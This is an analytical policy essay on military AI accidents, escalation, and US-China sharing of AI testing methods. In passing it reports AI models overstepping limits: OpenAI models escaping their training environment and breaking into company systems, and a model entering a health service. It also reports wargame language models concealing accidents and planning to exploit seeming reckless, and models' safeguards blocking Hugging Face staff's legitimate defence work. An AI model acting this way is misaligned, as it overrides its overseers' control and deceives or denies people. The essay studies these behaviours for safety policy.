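On September 26, 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. The satellite system behind the warning, Oko, had entered service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready, according to the AI Incident Database. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* explains that the satellites were picking up light reflected from clouds. As more clouds caught the light, the number of reported launches rose to five.

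The United States had done nothing, so the system's malfunction was itself the misreading. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. According to Physics Today, he did so because he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage of missiles instead of five, he doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

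Both kinds of predictability helped him. He had a fairly clear idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war, and the warning did not match it. He also knew Oko's weaknesses, because he spent most of his time working on its software. An officer who had only been told that the system had passed its tests would have had less reason to doubt it.

It is hard to say how close this came to war. The warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, in which case other people could also have doubted them or acted on them. Oko followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. A modern neural network could be harder to judge, since its developers would have no real nuclear attacks to train it on and would have to use simulated ones.

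The Soviet Union, and later Russia, changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections and built up a record of natural events that can look like launches. Such information may be among the better things for nuclear rivals to exchange, because neither side wants the other to mistake a cloud for an attack. But it might also help an enemy hide or fake a launch.

### A clash between two unmanned boats

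Suppose a northern and a southern navy each send an armed unmanned boat into a disputed strait. Each navy has tested its boat thoroughly, and each boat uses force only if attacked.

The northern boat swerves to avoid a drifting fishing net and is now heading straight for the southern boat. The southern boat's software classifies a fast approach at close range as an attempt to ram, and jams the northern boat's radio as a warning. The northern boat's software counts jamming as an attack, so it opens fire. Within a minute, the southern government has a video of a northern boat charging and shooting. The northern government says its boat was avoiding a fishing net, but the net has drifted away. The southern government can't inspect the software, and it fears that other northern boats are about to attack, so it sinks two of them. The northern navy tries to recall the rest, but the jamming blocks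 its orders.

Both boats behaved as their navies expected from testing. The trouble came from how the boats' rules interacted, which neither navy could have found by testing only its own boat. Horowitz and Scharre point to financial markets, where even simple trading algorithms have produced unexpected results by reacting to one another.

A shared testing protocol would reduce the risk of unintended escalation only if it covered encounters with foreign vessels, which would require each navy to know something about how the other's boats behave. The two navies could publish a short list of what their boats treat as an attack. They could then simulate an encounter and discover that one navy's boats treat the other's warning as an attack. Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave toward each other, partly modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They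 also suggest a hotline, which would help keep an incident from escalating, provided the boats can still receive orders.

### When trust runs ahead of performance

The risk of an accident also depends on how much people trust the system. Horowitz describes three stages in the life of a technology. At first, people expect more of it than it can do and stop checking its output carefully, a habit known as automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust while the technology keeps improving, until they trust it less than they should, which Horowitz calls the trust gap. With more experience, their expectations come to match what the technology can do, a stage he calls calibration.

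Horowitz gives an example of a trust gap from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loaders because soldiers knew them, even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With AI, an overconfident military might rely on an algorithm to detect enemy missiles, with no one like Petrov to question its warnings. A military with a trust gap might instead ignore a good algorithm that would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems.

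The account is a conceptual model, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. But the model helps explain when a shared test will reduce the risk of escalation. If the rival trusts its system too much, an accurate test with bad results will make its officers check more carefully or take the system out of service. If the rival trusts it too little, an accurate test will lead to more use, which may prevent some errors but could also lead to risk compensation. A poor test that the system passes easily does the most harm, because it gives officers a reason to stop looking for remaining faults.

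Even the claim that a system has been tested can change how future officers respond to its advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a few seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time with the extensively tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the other. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. Among 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, the description of the testing had no significant effect.

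Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets respond sensibly to evidence of reliability. The cadets were also less prone to automation bias than the public. But the experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The label alone nearly doubled how often cadets changed their minds. If a rival's officers react the same way, a shared protocol will increase their trust whether or not the protocol is any good. The participants were students with little at stake, so the effect on experienced officers could be larger or smaller.

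In an earlier version of the experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults and found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much. Those who knew the least were slightly averse to it, and those who knew the most were better calibrated. Explaining what a test cannot detect may therefore do as much for safety as sharing the test itself.

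Good performance can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a target-recognition system is wrong in 1 percent of cases and its operator catches 80 percent of the errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 0.2 percent of cases. If testing halves the error rate but the operator relaxes and catches only 60 percent of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is still 0.2 percent.

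### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can study escalation by putting people or language models in charge of imaginary crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models ran eight invented nations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) recounts that all five models tested showed some escalation, even though they had peaceful options.

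*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) included accidental escalation in 21 simulated games between two nuclear powers, whose leaders were played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

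Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents that an act had been unintended, but none ever did. Opponents attributed the accidents to aggression or unreliability, and some models planned to exploit the impression that they were reckless. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a severe action short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

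This supports the idea that a rival will tend to interpret a malfunction as deliberate, at least when language models do the interpreting. It is weaker evidence on whether transparency would help, because a model in the game could only have claimed that an accident had happened. It had no logs to show, no inspectors to invite and no record of previously disclosed faults.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility, where each side believes what the other says it will do, sped up escalation. The evidence is thin, with only one game for each pairing. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides were highly credible and the game ended in a knockout after seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible to each other, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. A more cautious reading is that predictability stabilizes a crisis if the predictable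 behavior is restraint.

A model's restraint can depend on the scenario in which it is tested. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios. Still, a military that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, and might have relied on it in a crisis with a deadline.

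*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. It used 9,514 prompts, made by varying 151 scenarios written by experts, and asked eight models to choose a course of action in each. Every model answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the Chinese model ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23 percent. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

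All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked one of these models for advice could often get a different answer by asking again, so the model was not very predictable even to its owner. Some of the variation arose because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers more random. A military could reduce that randomness, but doing so would not make bad advice safer. The multiple-choice format also differs from how military staff would use such a model, and by late 2026 newer models had overtaken the ones used in both studies.

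These experiments suggest that a protocol for testing military decision aids should include repeated runs, different countries in the same role, and scenarios with and without time pressure. Testers should also vary the language. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. An American protocol might therefore give misleading results if a Chinese tester only translated it. Sharing this advice would carry fairly little risk, since measuring a model's consistency does not make the model better at planning an attack.

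CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* proposes that experts from several countries build such tests together, including tests for early-warning systems. It acknowledges that states may hide systems that perform badly. A state that hid its results would still learn about a problem, but a rival could not use those results to interpret the system's behavior.

Experiments with people would be better evidence of how governments react. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame in which players on the American side learned that their new AI weapon had misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The organizers had told some teams that the weapon was accurate and its crew well trained, and others the opposite. A similar game could put players on the Chinese side and vary what they know about American testing, to measure directly whether a reputation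 for good testing makes people more likely to believe that an attack was deliberate.

### Does fear of accidents keep the peace?

Some risk of accidental war may be useful because it can deter states from starting confrontations. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too by using "the threat that leaves something to chance". An opponent may not believe a government that says it will start such a war on purpose, but the government can take steps that raise the risk of one starting by accident. The opponent may then back down to escape the risk. By this logic, unreliable AI makes confrontations more frightening, so a state that helps its rival fix it weakens a deterrent to starting them.

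As with extra drone patrols, a test that halves the danger of each confrontation still lowers the total danger unless the number of confrontations at least doubles. Danger also makes leaders more careful only if they know about it. The fault behind Oko's false alarm in 1983 could not have made American leaders more careful, because they did not know about it. With neural networks, even the owner may not know where the faults are. Schelling's threat gives an opponent a reason to back down only if backing down lowers the risk. Governments can lower an alert or call back a fleet, but they cannot switch off a fault they have not found. Testing removes mostly the risk from such hidden faults, so governments can still use the risks they are able to reduce, such as those from alerts and fleet movements.

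Payne's simulations show little sign that danger makes leaders careful. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. But Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the simulations are weak evidence against Schelling.

Horowitz raises a different version of the argument, in which fear keeps militaries from fielding unsafe systems. Doubts about whether anyone can validate AI have slowed its adoption in the American armed forces. A shared test could remove similar doubts in a rival's military, and would have the largest effect if that military were cautious.

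Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. Countries without that confidence, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. If so, fear of accidents is least likely to restrain the governments whose nuclear forces are already under the most pressure to act quickly. If such a government is going to field an AI system anyway, withholding a good safety test only leaves more of the system's faults undiscovered.

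### Is a predictable opponent easier to exploit?

Payne's results seem to support the objection that predictability invites aggression. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then followed through. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of its games against other models. A rival could gradually push a navy out of the strait in the same way if the navy's boats always turn away when another vessel comes within 500 meters.

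But unpredictability did not help in the simulation either. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it had the lowest win rate of the three models, at 33 percent. GPT-5.2's problem was that its opponents could count on it to give way. A boat known to hold its course and return fire is just as predictable but much harder to coerce.

A navy can also choose which behavior to make predictable. It can tell a rival what its boats treat as an attack while keeping secret how they search, hide or coordinate once fighting starts. The rival can still exploit what it is told. If the navy announces that its boats fire only when fired upon, the rival knows that it can jam, ram or board them without being shot at. Adding ramming to the list of triggers protects the boats better, but a swerve to avoid a fishing net can then look like ramming and start a battle.

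## Whether a rival will accept and use what it is offered

A shared test can lower the risk of escalation only if the rival runs it and acts on the results. Four things have to happen first, and any of them can fail:

1. The rival agrees to talk.
2. It accepts the material and lets its own experts work with it.
3. Its companies and laboratories apply the material to civilian AI.
4. Its armed forces apply it to weapons and decision aids.

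If $q_1$ to $q_4$ are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, the chance that the material reaches the armed forces is

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times q_3 \times q_4$$

If the four steps had made-up chances of 90, 60, 60 and 30 percent, the chance of completing all of them would be about 10 percent. A protocol that would cut a navy's accidents by 40 percent if used would then cut them by only about 4 percent on average. A navy can also skip the first three steps by reading a public manual.

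The rival can gain militarily without completing all four steps, since its hackers can use any elicitation technique in a protocol as soon as they read it. But the sharer can benefit from fewer accidents only if someone runs the safety test.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, failed. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Knight and Singer attribute the failure to mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls.

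That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could accept this principle without changing a weapon or showing anyone a test.

When President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). But the governments did not formalize even a dialogue at that meeting, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

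Accidents over the summer made the subject more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from their training environment. Acting as a swarm, they broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

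On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Trump and Xi agreed to the channel later that week in Washington. According to both the White House's account, described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due by or in November, and to a channel for incidents. Neither account mentions testing. CBS News' *Trump and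 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list testing. The governments had still not announced a separate date for the November round.

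Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

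| Subject | Who announced it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | Agreed as a principle |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, September 2026 | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | Agreed, without public rules for its use |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, November 2026 | Expected by the United States |
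| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, November 2026 | Agreed according to Trump, but undefined |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, November 2026 | Agreed according to Bessent |

The two countries have agreed to talk, but they have not publicly agreed to share testing methods. The commitment on military decisions comes closest to a safety standard for weapons, but its scope is unclear. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone's decision to fire on a fishing boat, but few people would call that a major operation. Even under the broader wording, human involvement may not be enough. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an officer's order released the interceptor by mistake.

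### A channel that someone has to answer

China and the United States have a poor record with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The governments have not said who will staff the new channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

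Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy proposes designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. He told Lim and Kok that this would require only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

A classification of incidents could also be a first step toward shared testing. The two governments would have to agree on when a model has escaped its owner's control, and testers need the same definition to set a pass mark. After a few alerts, engineers would want to know whether the other side had tested for the failures reported. But the channel covers only incidents that a government chooses to report, and a navy that has lost control of a secret system may not report it.

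### Sharing how to test but not what the tests find

Knight and Singer want the two countries to coordinate testing and safeguards while still competing. The countries would discuss how to organize red teams, how to use language models as automated attackers, and how to test agents that write code or browse the web. For biological risks, Knight and Singer suggest studies that measure whether an AI model helps people of varying skill make a dangerous compound. The countries could exchange laboratory security rules and harmless stand-ins for the dangerous experiments. Each side would keep private its specific attack tactics and its methods for eliciting help from a model.

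Knight and Singer make a similar distinction for safeguards. Content filters and limits on use sit outside the model, so experts can discuss them without explaining how they built the model. Knight and Singer would exclude any method that requires access to a model's inner workings.

Supporters of sharing argue most convincingly that a dangerous model can hurt both countries, whichever one it comes from. They cite US government research in which R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common methods of getting around safeguards worked on DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. These figures describe models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about Chinese models now.

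The plan's weak point is the distinction between a method and a tactic. Advice to use a language model as an attacker is fairly general, but explaining how to make that attacker work well also teaches elicitation. If the experts share only generalities, the rival may learn little that it couldn't have read already.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October event at the Brookings Institution where three other experts favored starting smaller. One, Kyle Chan of Brookings, suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited and perhaps already public information about incidents. Another, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

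Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test a model that may recognize it is being tested, and how to build a sandbox, a closed environment for running a model safely. Sandboxes look easiest for a rival to accept. Models from both countries have acted outside the limits of their tests, so neither government would be admitting to a problem that only its own developers have. Developers also have their own reasons to want a secure sandbox, since OpenAI's models hacked OpenAI as well as an outside company in the July incident.

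### The American fear of helping China catch up

Some American officials worry more about China's progress in AI than about Chinese AI accidents. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump opposes slowing development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up.

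For someone with these views, talks carry two dangers. Chinese experts might use them to learn how American developers get more out of their models, and any agreed restraint would hold the leader back more than the follower. The first worry has recent support. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation "groundless". If the agencies are right, some Chinese developers are already taking what they can from American models, and an American engineer who explained elicitation methods would make that easier.

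The second worry applies mainly to agreements that limit development. Exchanging test methods does not oblige anyone to slow down, although a developer that takes testing seriously may delay some releases.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, who says the United States also learns from dialogue, including where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. Without it, she says, Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it could also persuade Beijing to send people who know little, since neither side has much reason to bring its best testers if each comes mainly to learn about the other's weaknesses.

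Bessent both warns about China and leads the talks with it. He told CNBC in May that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". If he means that the talks depend on that lead, American willingness to share may not last. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmarks in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A smaller gap gives the United States more reason to worry about Chinese accidents, because the Chinese models are more powerful, and more reason to withhold anything that might help China close the rest of the gap.

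### The Chinese fear of containment

Chinese officials and state media have a different suspicion, that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development and cooperation with China on pacing, but also for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

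The Chinese side has some grounds for this, since the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. A safety test can also become a barrier if the leading power sets the pass mark. For example, a protocol might treat any model whose weights are publicly available as unsafe because its developer cannot withdraw it. That rule would fall mainly on China, because Chinese companies compete by releasing cheap open models, while most leading American models are closed. Pakistan's foreign minister made a related complaint at the UN Security Council, saying that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

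China also prefers a wider forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who welcomed talks with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. Chinese officials might therefore accept a test more readily if it came from a joint group or a neutral country. Knight and Singer suggest Britain as a go-between because its AI Security Institute has the expertise, but Beijing may not see a close American ally as neutral.

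The suspicion of containment can be answered. China can run a written test on its own computers without telling anyone the result, and it can change a pass mark it considers unfair. Unlike the American nuclear locks that Pakistan distrusted, a protocol need not contain foreign parts. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also reports that Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to keep AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. Having given safety as a reason for its own controls, China can hardly treat it as a pretext whenever Americans give the same reason.

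Some people close to the Chinese government want more contact. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. But an American official cannot tell from general support for dialogue whether a Chinese laboratory would be allowed to use an American test.

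### Use in civilian AI

China is better prepared to use shared civilian tests than it was at the time of the Geneva talks. Knight and Singer write that Chinese regulators have historically focused on "content security", or keeping models from giving politically unwelcome answers. A framework Chinese authorities published in September 2025 also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and models that replicate themselves beyond human control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution, tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several might deceive people strategically.

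Knight and Singer also offer a precedent from genetics. Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese authorities at first praised the work, then punished him after an international outcry. China outlawed unauthorized editing of inheritable genes, required central approval for human gene-editing research and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now resemble those of Europe and North America, "at least on paper".

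The case shows that China will adopt rules that foreigners have urged on it when a scandal makes the danger plain. It is weaker evidence about AI testing, because China had little to gain in its rivalry with the United States from a lone scientist's experiment on babies, whereas its AI companies are central to that rivalry. Foreign scientists also learned of the experiment because He Jiankui announced it, and a company that skips a safety test does not announce that it has done so.

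The United States would have to apply shared tests too, and its position is mixed. The German Marshall Fund describes the administration's reviews of models before release as forceful but nominally voluntary. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Chinese companies should adopt a test that American companies may decline.

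The governments also depend on companies, which do most of the testing. Lim and Kok say the talks lack private-sector involvement. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted, does include companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. American companies can therefore adopt a common practice before their government does, but the words "where appropriate" let them decide when outside testing applies.

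People may also abandon a safeguard that gets in their way. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, its staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead, as the company's head, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would have rated the American models' behavior a success. A recipient is more likely to keep using a protocol that also counts refusals of legitimate work.

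### Whether armed forces would use it

Success in the civilian talks would not lead a navy to adopt a test. The people conducting the talks are mostly economic officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, the September discussion took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. A treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for the economy do not run weapons tests. Knight and Singer recommend Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab as Chinese partners, but both are civilian institutions.

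The exchange Bessent expects would also leave out some military systems. It would cover practices for testing advanced models "before their release", and a navy does not release a ship-recognition network to the public. The exchange could still affect military decision aids built on commercial language models. If a Chinese company fixed a fault in a model and the military then bought that model, the military would get the fix without having agreed to anything. But nobody would have tested the model on military tasks, and the fault could return when the military retrained it.

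Armed forces do not always act on the tests they already have, as the US Army's handling of Patriot showed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that the office did redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office mainly oversees tests that the armed services run, so the cut may not reduce the number of tests, but it leaves fewer independent people to object when a service ignores a bad result.

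A Chinese officer might conclude from the cut either that the Americans no longer think independent testing is worth its cost, or that they want China to spend time on precautions they are dropping themselves. In both cases the officer has less reason to adopt an American protocol.

Chinese military writers seem to regard testing as a problem. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. The writers' concerns included how to test AI systems and whether soldiers could trust them. The articles predate current language models, and military writers may stress a weakness to win money for fixing it. Still, the articles suggest that parts of the Chinese military would be interested in outside help with testing.

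That interest makes China more likely to use a shared protocol, but it also supports the objection to sharing one. An officer who distrusts a drone and wants a better test is probably trying to find out whether the drone is fit for combat. The military may adopt the parts of a protocol that measure how well a system finds its targets and skip those that measure how often it attacks the wrong ones. Whoever shares the protocol can make this harder by offering a test that measures only mistaken attacks, such as a set of encounters with fishing boats.

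The sharer might never find out what China did with the protocol, since China would have as much reason for secrecy as Pakistan had with American security equipment. Technical questions from China would probably mean it was using the protocol, because engineers who try to run someone else's test usually find steps that do not fit their own system. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the Chinese navy had set the protocol aside or that its engineers were not allowed to ask.

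## Weighing a stronger rival against fewer accidents

Opponents of sharing conclude that the sharer loses more from a stronger rival than it gains from fewer accidents. An official can test this claim only by measuring the loss and the gain in the same unit. Lives are the simplest unit, but the official would also have to convert a war's losses of ships, money and territory into lives.

The yearly benefit to the sharer is

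$$q \times p \times e \times L \times [1-(1-r)(1+k)]$$

and the yearly cost is

$$q \times w \times G + X$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $q$ is the chance that the rival adopts what it receives.
- $p$ is the yearly chance that the rival's systems cause a serious incident.
- $e$ is the chance that the incident escalates into a war. It is not the enmity of the race models.
- $L$ is the sharer's loss in that war.
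- $r$ is the share by which the test cuts accidents per patrol, and $k$ is the growth in patrols that the test causes.
- $w$ is the yearly chance of a deliberate war between the two.
- $G$ is the extra loss the sharer would suffer in a deliberate war because the rival's systems are better.
- $X$ is the yearly cost of exposure, meaning what the rival learns about the sharer.

The term in square brackets is the net fall in accidents, which turns negative if patrols grow beyond the break-even point. $X$ is not multiplied by $q$ because a rival can learn from a protocol without running it.

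### An example with invented figures

All the figures here are invented. Let one unit of loss be 100 lives, and let $q = 0.5$, $p = 0.02$, $e = 0.05$, $L = 1{,}000$, $r = 0.4$ and $k = 0.2$. An accidental war would then cost the sharer 100,000 lives and happen about once in a thousand years. The benefit is

$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 1.2) = 0.14$$

or 14 lives a year on average. For the cost, let $w = 0.01$, $G = 10$ and $X = 0.02$. A deliberate war is then ten times as likely as an accidental one, and the rival's better systems would kill 1,000 more of the sharer's people in it. The cost is

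$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 10 + 0.02 = 0.07$$

so sharing pays. If $G$ is 30 instead, the cost rises to 0.17 and sharing does not pay. The break-even value is $G = 24$.

With $G$ at 10, sharing is no longer worthwhile once patrols grow by about 43 percent. Patrols would have to grow by 67 percent to cancel the whole fall in accidents, but the threshold is well below that because the remaining fall must also make up for the military disadvantage.

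The chance of adoption, $q$, multiplies both the benefit and the military harm, so it would cancel out if exposure did no harm. A low chance of adoption is therefore a poor reason to withhold a protocol that reveals little. But a rival may use a protocol to improve its weapons and ignore the safety parts. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it does this, but only a 10 percent chance that its armed forces run the safety tests. The benefit falls to 0.028 while the harm stays at 0.07, so sharing now does more harm than good.

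### Three things to share

A shared definition of an AI incident is the easiest item to judge, and the September agreement still has no public one. The two governments do not use the same name for the subject. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", but EconoTimes notes that China's Foreign Ministry still called the talks an AI dialogue.

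An OpenAI case shows what a definition would have to settle. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The harm was small, but if the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether anyone had ordered the intrusion.

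A definition can make malfunctions less likely to escalate, though it does not prevent them. The formula multiplies $p$ by $e$, so $r$ can stand for a fall in either. Suppose the definition cuts the chance of escalation by 10 percent. It does not improve the rival's weapons, so $G$ is zero, and the sharer reveals only which events worry it. The case then depends on whether the definition lowers the risk of escalation at all. It might not if a government used the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or if the threshold were so low that officers stopped reading the alerts.

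An alert can also reveal how advanced the sender's AI is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this problem with two laboratories. One has evidence that its system has a dangerous capability and can publish a warning or stay silent. The other sees only whether a warning appears, then keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run. A confirmed hazard makes rushing riskier, but the warning may also suggest that the first laboratory has reached a milestone and that there is still time to catch up. Under a good definition, a government would therefore report what its system did and whether the danger continues, without having to describe the system's abilities.

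A protocol for testing drone recall is a harder case. Testers would order drones to return at unexpected moments, such as during an approach to a foreign ship or under jamming, and record how many turned back and how quickly. These tests could also help put into practice the November understanding, reported by Military Times, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, because a commander who cannot call a drone back is involved only until launch.

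Suppose the protocol cuts the risk of accidental war per patrol by 20 percent. If it covers only a link that carries the order to return, $G$ might be as low as 2. The result then depends on $k$, because an admiral who can recall drones has a reason to send out more of them. Sharing is clearly worthwhile if patrols increase by 10 percent, but at 20 percent its benefit only equals its harm. If the extra patrols go into disputed waters and are twice as dangerous as the old ones, the two are already equal at 10 percent.

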